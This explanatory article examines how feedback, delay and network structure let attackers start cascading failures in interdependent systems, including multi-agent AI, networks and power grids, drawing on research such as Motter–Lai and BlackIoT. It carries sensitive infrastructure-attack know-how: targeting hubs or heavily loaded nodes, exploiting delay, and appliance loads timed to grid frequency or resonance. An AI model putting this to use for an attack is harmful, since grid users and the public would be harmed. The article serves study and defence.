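# How attackers can trigger cascading failures in interdependent autonomous systems

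## What makes coupled autonomous systems unstable

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Examples include grid controllers, self-driving vehicles, trading programs, cloud services and language-model agents, which use a large language model to choose actions and operate software tools. More generally, an agent is any autonomous system that acts among others. Agents respond to one another's prices, positions, loads and messages. In a cascading failure, one failure helps cause the next, and so on, until the damage far exceeds the event that began it. Most known cases began by accident, but an attacker who understands how the systems react to one another may be able to start one deliberately. The reasons come largely from control engineering, the study of devices that measure a quantity and correct it.

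### Basic terms

Two systems are coupled when the state or output of one changes the other. For example, when two flats share a water pipe, one tenant filling a bath weakens the other's shower. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns a system's output to it as input, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. Turning up the volume raises the gain, and once each trip returns more sound than went in, a cough into the microphone grows into a howl instead of dying away. Engineers call a system unstable when small disturbances grow in this way.

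A bank run illustrates the remaining terms. The trigger, the event that starts the failure, is a false rumour that sends a few depositors to withdraw their money. Their queue then frightens people who never heard the rumour. This is the sustaining effect, the feedback that keeps a failure going after its trigger has gone, so a denial may come too late. Computer services can similarly stay overloaded after a flood of requests has ended. If the bank cannot repay its lenders and some of them fail too, there is a cascade, much as a failed power line can overload the lines that take up its current. If nobody in town can make a payment any more, the failure is systemic, meaning that the whole system has lost its function, including the parts the rumour never touched. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of security in AI agents, describes the software equivalent, in which one agent's failure,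 a hostile disturbance or a contest over resources spreads along the links between agents until service collapses everywhere.

### Gain and delay

Suppose a quantity deviates from its normal value by 1, and each step multiplies the deviation by the loop gain. With a gain of 0.9, the deviation falls to 0.35 after ten steps. With a gain of 1.1, it grows to 2.59 after ten steps and exceeds 117 after fifty. In real systems, the growth stops when a stock runs out, a safety device trips or a person notices.

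Two booksellers' pricing programs showed this instability in 2011, when each set its price for an out-of-print textbook as a multiple of the other's. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices daily in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reprints. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and some hours later the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the new figure. The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, a book priced at 100 dollars passes 23 million dollars on the fifty-second day. The more expensive copy peaked at 23.7 million dollars. The next day the cheaper seller's price dropped to 106.23 dollars, and the same coupling soon brought the other down to 134.97 dollars.

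Each rule had a plausible purpose. One seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that the other did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if an order came in. Prices would have stopped spiraling upward if the first seller had undercut by 22 percent instead of a fraction of one percent.

Delay can destabilise a loop even when every correction has a sensible size. Anyone who has adjusted an unfamiliar shower knows the problem: the water takes a few seconds to respond, the bather keeps turning the tap, and the temperature overshoots. A standard model of this is

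x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here x is the deviation from the target, k is the strength of the correction, and d is the age of the measurement in steps. S. A. Levin and R. M. May published the exact stability condition in 1976. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (1999) restates it and extends it to systems with two variables. In the notation used here, the deviation decays to zero if and only if 0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The table applies the condition to a controller with k = 0.8 that starts after the deviation has been 1 for some time.

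| Delay in steps | k must stay below | What happens with k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | shrinks at once: 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | shrinking swings, with peaks of −0.76, 0.55, −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.618 | growing swings, with peaks of −1.56, 2.15, −3.20 |
| 3 | 0.445 | growing swings, with peaks of −2.36, 5.00, −10.50 |

The controller is the same in every row. With a delay of two steps, it keeps correcting a deviation after the deviation has gone, which creates a larger one in the opposite direction, and the process then repeats in reverse. A designer can restore stability by lowering k, for example to 0.5, but the system then corrects ordinary disturbances more slowly.

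### What an attacker can change

Control engineers describe attackers by their resources. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) lists prior knowledge of the system, data the attacker can read while the system runs, and signals the attacker can alter. An attack is then a rule that turns knowledge and data into altered signals. Much of the later literature assumes the attacker knows the system completely. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues defend this assumption as a useful worst case but grant that real attackers may know only part of the system, or nothing about it. They also use the smallest number of components an attacker must control as a proxy for how likely an attack is, since an attack that needs one sensor is easier to carry out than one that needs twenty.

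An attacker may need only one system in a coupled group. The attacker can vary that system's inputs, outputs, timing, and number of copies.

A false input or output pushes the loop away from its normal state. If the loop gain is 0.9, the effect of a single push fades, but a push of 1 repeated at every step produces a deviation that settles at 10, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With a gain of 0.99, it would settle at 100. A loop with a gain just below 1 therefore magnifies persistent interference even though it is formally stable.

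An attack on timing needs no false data. In the controller above, delaying each reading by one extra step moves the loop from the second row of the table to the third. Adding identical controllers raises the gain because their corrections add up. If each one applies a correction of 0.3 to the same deviation, using readings one step old, three give a total of 0.9, which is below the limit of 1, and a fourth raises the total to 1.2.

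To exploit any of this, an attacker has to know in which direction the members react, roughly how strongly and how late, and how close the loop already is to its limit. In the bookselling case, Eisen needed only the public listing to work out both multipliers. He and the people he talked to began to think about ways to exploit programs whose next price they could predict to five digits, though nobody is known to have done so. Two programs with fixed rules are a very easy target. A market or a power grid has far more members, many of which change their behaviour, so an attacker who misjudges them may cause only a disturbance that fades.

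### Sabotage, attack and accident

Ordinary sabotage does damage roughly in proportion to effort, but an attack that exploits how a system adapts can do disproportionate damage. Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta drew this contrast early for computer networks in *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources*. Flooding an internet service takes enough traffic to exceed its capacity, and they put the number of hijacked computers behind the MyDoom flood at 100,000 to 200,000. They studied attacks that instead exploit the rules by which senders slow down when a link is congested and speed up again afterwards. They compared attacks by potency, which in its simplest form is damage divided by cost, and supported their analysis with simulations and internet experiments. The attacks exploit the way senders cut their rate sharply and recover slowly, but they found that this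 behaviour also lets users share a link fairly. Other rules would weaken the attacks but make sharing less fair.

In an unstable loop, the damage barely depends on how hard the attacker pushes. With a gain of 1.1 per step, a push of 1 grows past 1,000 in 73 steps, and a push of 0.1 takes 97, only 24 steps longer.

A loop that is always unstable will run away on any disturbance, and one will usually occur by chance before an attacker acts. The booksellers' programs, for example, ran away without an attacker. Deliberate attack matters most for systems that are stable in normal use but that someone can destabilize, for example by adding delay or copies, and for systems that withstand small shocks but fail under large ones. It also matters where only a rare combination of events does harm, because an attacker can arrange a combination that would seldom occur by chance. Accidents are therefore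 good evidence that a dangerous reaction exists in working systems, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have produced it at will.

### The taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the most widely used classification of these problems for AI. It distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as between competing sellers. The report also identifies seven risk factors behind these failures. Four concern what each agent knows that others do not, which traits training and competition favour, whether agents can trust one another's promises, and whether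 a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has. The other three, network effects, destabilising dynamics and multi-agent security, bear directly on cascades.

Network effects arise from how agents are connected. A small change to some agents or links can alter the behaviour of the whole group, and a system that works as intended locally may still contribute to serious harm globally. The report also counts among these effects the risk that many agents built on the same few models will share the same faults.

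Agents that adapt to one another can produce destabilising dynamics, including feedback loops, endless cycles, chaos (in which tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different outcomes) and phase transitions (abrupt changes in a system's overall behaviour after a small change in its conditions). Hammond and colleagues cite several theoretical studies which found that chaos can become the norm among learning agents as their number grows, but they knew of no such case in frontier AI systems when they wrote their report.

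Multi-agent security covers threats that exist because many agents interact. Its entry on cascading security failures describes local attacks that have catastrophic effects on the whole system and are hard to recover from, partly because defenders may struggle to find the component that failed.

The taxonomy's factors are not presented as mutually exclusive or complete, and the 2010 stock market "flash crash" appears under both network effects and destabilising dynamics. The taxonomy sorts mechanisms but does not estimate how often each one occurs.

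### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as system behaviour that arises from the interaction of components and that nobody can deduce from the components individually. They point out that components that each behave well do not always produce a system that behaves well, so the system has to be assessed as a whole.

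In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions that had them move left. Either rule clears the road if everyone follows it. Together, the two models failed to make way in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The model is now old and the experimenters built in the conflict, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate on real roads. But testing each model only with copies of itself would have missed the problem.

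Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns from rewards which action to prefer. Mathematicians have proved that a single program using Q-learning reaches the best strategy under modest conditions, but the proof assumes that nothing else in its environment is learning. When several programs with partly conflicting goals use the method, each keeps adjusting to the others, and their strategies can cycle without ever settling.

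Testing a component in isolation misses such faults because it removes the feedback loop that causes them. The cheaper bookseller's program would have passed a test against a fixed rival price, since it would have returned a price 0.17 percent lower every time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that security failures in groups of agents are likewise a property of the interaction graph (the pattern of who communicates with whom), and that strengthening each agent separately cannot be enough. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) agrees, but it is not wholly independent evidence because it takes its list of risk factors from Hammond and colleagues.

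A stricter test would require each agent to pass on less of a disturbance than it receives. This guarantees that a single ring of agents is stable, however long it is, because the loop gain is a product of numbers below 1. Engineers use versions of this guarantee, but it fails when agents respond to several others at once, because the influences add up. Suppose each of four agents copies 0.4 of any deviation it detects in another. If they form a ring in which each responds to one neighbour, a deviation they all share shrinks to 0.4 of its size at every step. If each responds to all three others, the deviation is multiplied by 1.2 at every step and is about six times as large after ten steps.

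## How one failure spreads through a network

An agent that copies 0.4 of every deviation reacts to small disturbances as well as large ones. But many real components work normally up to a limit and then fail completely, as a power line does when it carries too much current. Three well-known models from the 2000s describe how such failures spread through a network of nodes, such as power stations or computers, joined by links. A node's degree is its number of links, and the mean degree is the average over all nodes.

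### Load redistribution

Five pumps share a load of 50 equally. Each carries 10 and can carry at most 12. If one breaks down, the other four must carry 12.5 each, so they all fail. With a capacity of 13, all four would survive.

More generally, let n identical units each carry a load L and have a capacity of (1 + α)L, so that α is the spare capacity as a fraction of the normal load. If m units fail, the remaining n − m share the total load nL. They survive only if

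nL/(n − m) ≤ (1 + α)L, or equivalently α ≥ m/(n − m)

Five pumps need at least 25 percent spare capacity to withstand one failure, so a capacity of 12 (20 percent spare) is too little and a capacity of 13 (30 percent spare) is enough. Withstanding two failures takes 67 percent, so an attacker who disables two pumps at once still brings down the system with a capacity of 13. In general, the attacker has to disable more than α/(1 + α) of the units, where α is the spare capacity as a fraction of the normal load. With 20 percent spare capacity, that is more than a sixth of the units, or at least 17 out of 100.

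Real components rarely have identical limits. Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini (2015), in *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids*, studied the same mechanism with unequal lines. Suppose the capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 20 and every line starts with the same load ℓ. Once a fraction f of the lines has failed, each survivor carries ℓ/(1 − f), which exceeds the capacity of a fraction ℓ/(20(1 − f)) of the original lines. The cascade stops when this fraction equals f, so f(1 − f) = ℓ/20. The left side never exceeds 1/4, so the cascade cannot stop if ℓ is above 5. Increasing the load from 4.9 to 5.1 raises the share of lines that fail from 43 percent to 100 percent.

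This model exaggerates the final damage. It keeps the total load constant, but in a real blackout the load falls as failures cut off customers. A real grid can also split into islands that keep working.

Real networks also don't share load equally. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of energy or information along the shortest route between them. A node's load is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity is 1 + α times its normal load. Removing a node forces traffic onto other routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails, which shifts traffic again, and this repeats until no node is overloaded. Most nodes carry little traffic and can be removed without consequence, but the loss of a busy one may start a large cascade.

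### Threshold adoption

Some failures spread because nodes copy their neighbours' state. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each node starts in state 0 and switches permanently to state 1 once the share of its neighbours in state 1 reaches a threshold φ. State 1 can stand for adopting a new technology, joining a riot or breaking down. Because the rule depends on a share, a single neighbour has less influence on a node with many links. With a threshold of 0.18, one switched neighbour is enough to switch a node with five neighbours (20 percent) but not a node with six (17 percent).

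Watts called a node vulnerable if a single neighbour can switch it. For a node with k links, this requires φ ≤ 1/k. A small trigger can spread through a large random network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends throughout it. The condition for such a cluster is

(1/z) Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > 1

Here z is the mean degree, pₖ is the fraction of nodes that have k links, and ρₖ is the probability that such a node is vulnerable. A link is k times as likely to lead to a node with k links as to a node with one, and that node can then pass the disturbance along its k − 1 other links. The left side is therefore the average number of links on which the disturbance leaves for each link on which it arrives, much like a loop gain.

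If the threshold is 0.18 and links are placed at random, this number is 0.79 at a mean degree of 0.8, 1.94 at 3, 1.33 at 5 and 0.34 at 8. Very sparse networks have too few links to carry a cascade. In dense networks, most nodes have too many neighbours for one failed neighbour to make them fail. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a rough rule that large cascades are possible only when the threshold is below 1 divided by the mean degree. Diseases behave differently, since extra contacts make an epidemic more likely.

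In networks just below the upper limit of density, nearly every shock dies out at once, but very rarely one reaches the vulnerable cluster. Once that cluster has switched, the more resistant nodes have several switched neighbours, so they switch too. In one set of 1,000 trials, Watts saw only one large cascade, which spread to essentially the whole network. The shock that caused it looked no different in advance from the other 999. An attacker who knew where the vulnerable cluster was would not have to wait for a random shock to reach it.

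### Mutual dependence between two networks

A power station may need a control computer, which in turn needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this with two networks of equal size. Each node in one network depends on a single partner in the other, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest connected part of its own network.

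In a small example of the repeated pruning that follows, six power stations form a chain in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6, and their six control computers form another in the order 2-6-3-5-1-4.

1. Pair 6 fails. The other stations remain connected, but computer 2 has lost its only link, so pair 2 fails.
2. Without station 2, station 1 is cut off from 3, 4 and 5, so pair 1 fails.
3. Without computer 1, computer 4 is cut off from 3 and 5, so pair 4 fails.
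4. Without station 4, stations 3 and 5 have no connection to each other, and nothing remains of the network.

If the power network had stood alone, losing station 6 would have left the other five stations connected. In general, the pruning stops when the remaining nodes are connected to one another in both networks, and only these nodes still function.

For large random networks, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how much survives. Let p be the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, z the mean degree and S the fraction that still works at the end. A node has no link to the surviving part with probability e^(−zS). In a single network, the surviving fraction satisfies

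S = p(1 − e^(−zS))

With two dependent networks of the same mean degree, a node needs a connection in both, so the probability is squared:

S = p(1 − e^(−zS))²

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When S is small, 1 − e^(−zS) is approximately zS, so the right side of the single-network equation is about pzS. A surviving part then exists whenever p is above 1/z, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/z. In the dependent pair, the right side is about pz²S², which is smaller than S when S is tiny. A small surviving part cannot sustain itself because too few of its nodes have connections in both networks. The equation has no solution except zero until p reaches 2.4554/z, where the surviving fraction is already 1.2564/z.

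With a mean degree of 4, a single network keeps a large connected part until 75 percent of its nodes fail. The pair of dependent networks collapses after losing about 39 percent. At that threshold, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31 percent to almost none.

Near the threshold, the collapse can also appear to stop. In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network, the surviving part stayed almost the same size through many rounds of pruning. Some runs then settled with a large part intact, while others fell apart completely. Small random variations in the networks caused the difference, so an operator watching the plateau would have had little way to predict the outcome.

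### Random loss and deliberate attack

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated accidents by removing nodes at random and attacks by removing nodes starting with the most connected. They measured damage by the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. The difference between accidents and attacks was largest in scale-free networks, where most nodes have only a few links but a few hubs have very many. Motter and Lai removed only one node and counted how many others the resulting cascade disabled or disconnected.

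| Network | Removed | Random removal | Removal of the most connected or most loaded | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model, 10,000 nodes | 5% of nodes | routes no longer | routes twice as long | Albert and colleagues |
| Internet map, 6,209 nodes | 2.5% of nodes | routes no longer | routes more than three times as long | Albert and colleagues |
| Scale-free model, about 5,000 nodes, 20% spare capacity | 1 node | almost no damage | more than 60% of nodes lost | Motter and Lai |
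| Internet map, 6,474 nodes, 40% spare capacity | 1 node | cascades rare | more than 20% of nodes lost | Motter and Lai |
| Western US power grid, 4,941 nodes, 100% spare capacity | 1 node | no large cascade | more than half of nodes lost | Motter and Lai |

Networks with hubs tolerate random failures because these rarely hit a hub. In an example with 130 nodes, Albert and colleagues found that the five best-connected nodes had direct links to more than 60 percent of the network. A random failure has a 4 percent chance of hitting one of those five, but an attacker can target them deliberately. When an attacker keeps removing the best-connected nodes, the scale-free model breaks into fragments after losing 18 percent of its nodes, and the Internet map after losing about 3 percent. Food webs also break up sooner when the most connected species disappear first, after losing 20 percent of species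 rather than the roughly 95 percent it takes when losses are random, according to Albert and Barabási's review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2002).

Attackers gain no such advantage in networks without hubs. Motter and Lai built a network of 5,000 nodes with exactly three links each and only 5 percent spare capacity. Removing a node caused no cascade, whichever type of node they tried. In a scale-free network with about the same number of links and the same spare capacity, an attack on one key node left less than 10 percent of the network connected.

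The power grid in the table has no pronounced hubs, but its load is very uneven. Removing its most heavily loaded nodes caused a large cascade, but removing its best-connected ones did not. An attacker with only a map of the lines could therefore have picked the wrong targets. In Watts's model, too, the benefit of targeting depends on the network. Near the limits of the range in which cascades occur, the best-connected node is more likely than an average one to start a cascade, roughly by the ratio of their degrees. In dense random networks, targeting the best-connected node adds little because all nodes have similar degrees.

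Hubs lose their protective effect when networks depend on one another. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node does. Buldyrev and colleagues found that among interdependent networks with the same mean degree, those with more unequal degrees collapsed after smaller random losses, the opposite of what happens in a single network.

### Testing the models on power grids

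Studies based mainly on how the US power grid is connected have disagreed about which parts are most dangerous to lose. Albert and two co-authors concluded in 2004 that attacks on busy substations do the most harm. In 2009, Wang and Rong argued from similar data that attacks on lightly loaded substations could cause disproportionately large failures, and their paper drew attention from the American government and press.

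Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested such claims against a model of how electricity flows. Electricity divides among all available paths according to physical laws rather than taking the shortest route, so when a line fails, the extra current may appear on a distant parallel line instead of a neighbouring one. In their simulations, overloaded lines disconnected after a delay, which was shorter for worse overloads. If the grid split, each part had to rebalance supply and demand, sometimes by cutting off customers. The model still used a linear approximation and left out the motion of generators, and therefore the grid's frequency.

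They ran the flow model on a standard test system with 300 nodes and on 40 areas of the eastern US grid. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72 percent. Removing ten random nodes caused 20 percent, and removing the ten that carried the least power caused 5 percent, which contradicts Wang and Rong. Like the topological measures, the flow model showed that attacks generally do more harm than accidents.

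Connectivity loss, a topological measure, is the share of generators that an average node can no longer reach. Across all the simulations, its correlation with blackout size was only 0.48, and many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10 percent caused very large blackouts. Which attack ranked as the worst also depended on the measure. Removing the nodes on the largest number of shortest routes had the greatest effect on route length, removing those with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, and removing those carrying the most power caused the largest blackouts. A utility that used the wrong measure to decide which substations to protect could leave exposed the ones whose failure would cause the largest blackouts.

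Real blackouts also cast doubt on models in which failures pass only between neighbours. During the blackout in the western United States on 2 July 1996, the failures repeatedly jumped hundreds of kilometres. This is a problem for Watts's rule if its links represent power lines, but much less so for models of load redistribution. In *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015), Witthaut and Timme showed that even Motter and Lai's simple model produces overloads far from the first failure.

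*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) maps a power grid by linking one line to another if the first line's failure tends to cause the second's, even if the two are far apart. To build this influence graph, the researchers ran many physical simulations and recorded how many further failures each line caused, and which lines those were. In a small test system with nine lines, the failure of one line led to 3.8 others on average, while no other line averaged more than one. They also simulated the loss of every possible pair of components in a model of the Polish grid. Only 3,170 of about 4.19 million pairs, or roughly one in 1,300, caused any further failure, so an attacker choosing pairs at random would almost always cause only the initial damage.

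### Does coupling make a grid more fragile?

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, questioned whether links between power and communications are harmful, as many readers had concluded from the work on dependent networks. They connected varying numbers of nodes in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communication network, then removed 5 percent of the nodes at random.

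In a version of Buldyrev's model, every additional connection weakened the system, but in two physical models additional connections strengthened it. In those two models, the communication network collected measurements from overloaded lines so that a control centre could reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. The extra connections helped even when local power cuts could disable communication nodes. Only a third physical model produced the same result as Buldyrev's, and in that one losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers connected to it.

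The disagreement is therefore about what happens when control is lost. Buldyrev and colleagues assumed that a station stops as soon as its computer does. Korkali and colleagues considered this unrealistic for grids, where backup batteries and sound design keep stations and computers from failing together. But they simulated random breakdowns, in which a control system either works properly or stops working. An attacker who took over the system could send harmful commands, and their result doesn't show that coupling would help in that case.

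### How much the physics matters

Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) defended simple models in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*. They compared the Motter and Lai model, which sends flow along the shortest routes, with an approximation of real electrical flow and found similar patterns of blackout sizes. Spare capacity, the layout of the network and the order of failures mattered more than the exact rule for how power flows.

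The order in which overloaded lines fail matters because power flows shift almost instantly, while an overloaded line takes time to heat up and sag into trees. If the most overloaded line fails first, the new flow may relieve other lines before they fail. Kornbluth and colleagues tested this on a simplified model of the western US grid in which each line could withstand the loss of any other single line. The largest blackouts typically took out about 40 percent of the lines when all overloaded lines failed at once, but about 6 percent when only the most overloaded line failed at each step.

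Their results fit a simple model in which each failure causes b further failures on average. If b is below 1, cascades die out, though some grow large first when b is close to 1. If b is above 1, most cascades remain small but a few spread through much of the network, with hardly any in between. Blackouts in real grids come in all sizes, and *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) treats this as well established. Kornbluth and colleagues think the most likely reason is that utilities limit costs by buying only enough protection to keep b just below 1.

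This finding is compatible with the objections of Hines and colleagues. Kornbluth and colleagues asked how often cascades of each size occur after random failures, which a simple model may estimate well. But finding the substation whose loss would do the most damage requires knowing the actual flows. Detailed physical models remain too slow for most live use, so researchers also build faster statistical models, including influence graphs, to identify critical components, as *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (2025) describes.

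The most detailed of these tests covered the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) simulated this grid under 46 sets of conditions from different years, seasons and levels of demand, and started each cascade by removing three lines at random. Across all the simulations, only 10.8 percent of the lines failed through overload or a similar direct cause. Under any one set of conditions, well under 1 percent of the lines were vulnerable. In Texas, for example, about 48 of 7,637 were.

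Large cascades tended to begin when the three initial failures were close to one another and to this vulnerable set. Yang and colleagues likened this to Watts's model, in which a trigger has to touch the vulnerable cluster, although failures in a grid spread through overload rather than imitation. Which lines were vulnerable also changed with the season and demand. The same three failures could black out a region under some conditions and do no further damage under others, so an attacker would need to know the grid's current state as well as its layout.

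## Destabilising a power grid through the loads it serves

The cascades described so far began with the loss of a line, a power station or a control computer. An attacker could also start one by changing how much electricity customers use, without touching the grid's own equipment. Air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers increasingly take commands over the internet, and a single AI data centre can draw as much power as a city. Because a grid's controllers respond to every change in demand, anyone who can shift enough of it can trigger those responses.

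### How a grid keeps its balance

A grid can store very little electricity, so power stations must generate almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. Controllers judge the balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency follows the speed of the large spinning generators. When demand exceeds supply, the shortfall is drawn from the generators' rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Excess supply speeds them up and raises the frequency.

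The swing equation describes this for a grid with a single generator:

M · dω/dt = −D · ω − p

Here ω is the frequency's deviation from normal, dω/dt is its rate of change, and p is the extra load. M is the inertia, which is larger for heavier machines. D is the damping, the power that becomes available for each hertz the frequency falls. It comes partly from governors, which feed more steam or water to the turbines as they slow, and partly from customers' motors, which use less power at a lower frequency.

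Suppose M is 25 and D is 20, with load in percent of the total, frequency in hertz and time in seconds. If customers suddenly switch on 10 percent more load, the frequency starts to fall by 10/25 = 0.4 hertz per second. The fall slows as the damping takes effect, and the frequency settles 10/20 = 0.5 hertz below normal. Slower controllers then return it to 60 hertz over the following minutes.

Halving the inertia doubles the speed of the initial fall in frequency. In this equation the frequency still settles at the same level, but real governors take a few seconds to respond, and if the frequency falls fast it can reach a dangerous level before they do. Solar panels and many wind turbines add little inertia, so a grid that withstands a sudden change one day may not withstand the same change on a sunny or windy day.

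### Loads that react to frequency

A one-off change in load shifts the frequency but leaves the damping as it was, so later disturbances still die out. An attacker who can watch the frequency has another option, which is to make the load rise whenever the frequency falls and drop whenever it rises. If K is the strength of this response, then p = −K · ω, and the swing equation becomes

M · dω/dt = −(D − K) · ω

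The hostile response subtracts directly from the damping, so the grid is unstable once K exceeds D. The table shows the effect on a small disturbance in the example above.

| K | Remaining damping | Small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | halves every 0.9 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | halves every 1.7 seconds |
| 18 | 2 | halves every 8.7 seconds |
| 20 | 0 | neither grows nor shrinks |
| 24 | −4 | doubles every 4.3 seconds |

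With K at 24, an everyday deviation of 0.01 hertz grows to 1 hertz in about 29 seconds. The attacker has to move only 0.24 percent of the load at first, but 24 percent by the end. An attacker limited to 5 percent reaches that limit long before then, and the frequency settles 5/20 = 0.25 hertz from normal. Switching the same 5 percent all at once would have done as much. An attacker with a limited supply of load therefore gains little by reacting to the frequency in a grid with one generator, but gains much more in a grid that can swing.

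### Resonance

After a disturbance, generators in one region of a grid can speed up while those in another slow down. The power flowing between them then pulls them back together, but they overshoot, so the grid swings at its own natural rhythms, which engineers call modes. A load that varies in time with one of these rhythms adds a little to each swing, and the swings build up through resonance.

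Adding a spring to the one-generator equation gives a formula for its size. If the load varies by p above and below its average f times per second, and the natural rhythm is f₀ times per second, the frequency eventually swings by

p / √(D² + (2πM)² · (f − f₀²/f)²)

When f equals f₀, the second term under the root is zero and only damping limits the swing, to p/D. If the grid's natural rhythm is one swing per second, a load that varies by 1 percent at that rate moves the frequency by 0.05 hertz either way. At half or twice that rate, the same variation moves it by only about 0.004 hertz. Switching on the same 1 percent once causes a peak deviation of about 0.006 hertz.

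A load that reacts to frequency automatically stays in step with the swings. It also reduces damping, which makes the grid more sensitive to every other rhythmic load. With K at 16, the remaining damping is 4, and a separate 1 percent variation at the natural rhythm moves the frequency by 0.25 hertz instead of 0.05.

Resonance alone does not make a grid unstable. A swing driven by a changing load, called a forced oscillation, dies away when the load becomes steady again. In an unstable grid, the swing would keep growing even after the load steadied.

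### The dispute over hijacked appliances

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who switches huge numbers of hijacked appliances on or off at once. The attacker bypasses the grid's control systems, and the operator sees only a change in total demand, not which homes caused it.

The researchers tested the effect on frequency in a nine-node model that roughly represents the western United States but carries only 315 megawatts. A sudden 30 percent increase in load, or a 20 percent decrease, made every generator disconnect within ten seconds. An attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners to cause the increase. The researchers had no large grid model suitable for studying frequency, so they tested overloaded lines separately, on a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak. There, a 1 percent increase in load, or about 210,000 air conditioners, made 263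 lines fail and cut off 86 percent of the load.

In their other simulations, an extra load of 10 to 20 percent could disrupt the restart of a grid after a blackout, when operators run it as small islands with little inertia. An extra load of 5 percent at peak hours raised the cost of generation by 20 percent, because the operator had to buy power from expensive reserve plants. An attacker could do this to benefit the companies that own those plants.

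Huang, Cardenas and Baldick argued in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that the blackouts appeared because the simulations left out protections that grids already have. The most important is automatic load shedding, which cuts off preselected blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far, but spares hospitals and other critical users. Under their settings, modelled on those of the Texas grid, relays disconnect 5 percent of the load at 59.3 hertz, a total of 15 percent by 58.9 and 25 percent by 58.3. Generators disconnect to protect themselves only at lower frequencies, after two seconds at 58.0 hertz or immediately at 57.5.

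In the one-generator grid, an extra load of 15 percent would lower the frequency by 0.75 hertz, to 59.25. But at 59.3 hertz, load shedding disconnects 5 percent of the load, and the frequency settles at 59.5 instead. Huang and colleagues tested a 15 percent increase on the same nine-node grid that Soltan and colleagues had used. Load shedding cut power to some customers but kept every generator and line connected, whereas without it all the generators disconnected.

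Like Hines and colleagues, they let overloaded lines disconnect only after a delay, whereas the Polish simulation removed each line as soon as its flow exceeded its rating. Finally, they simulated frequency and line flows together for a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes.

| Study | Grid | Sudden change in load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | 9 nodes | +30% | all generators disconnect |
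| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 3,120 nodes | +1% | 263 lines fail, 86% of load lost |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +1% | no protection needed |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +10% | 5% of load shed, no cascade |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +30% | up to 25% of load shed, regions drift to different frequencies |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | −30% | 25% of generation disconnects, frequency returns close to normal |

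In the North American grid, a 10 percent increase in demand would require more than eight million air conditioners, and a 30 percent increase about 24 million.

The sharpest disagreement is about the 1 percent attack. Grid operators must be able to lose any single component without further failures. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, while 1 percent of its peak load is about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues therefore concluded that the Polish model did not meet this standard even before the attack. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated the comparison and argued that extra load in thousands of places affects line flows differently from the loss of one power station. It does, but a 1 percent increase spread evenly would raise most flows by only about 1 percent, which a grid with normal safety margins should tolerate.

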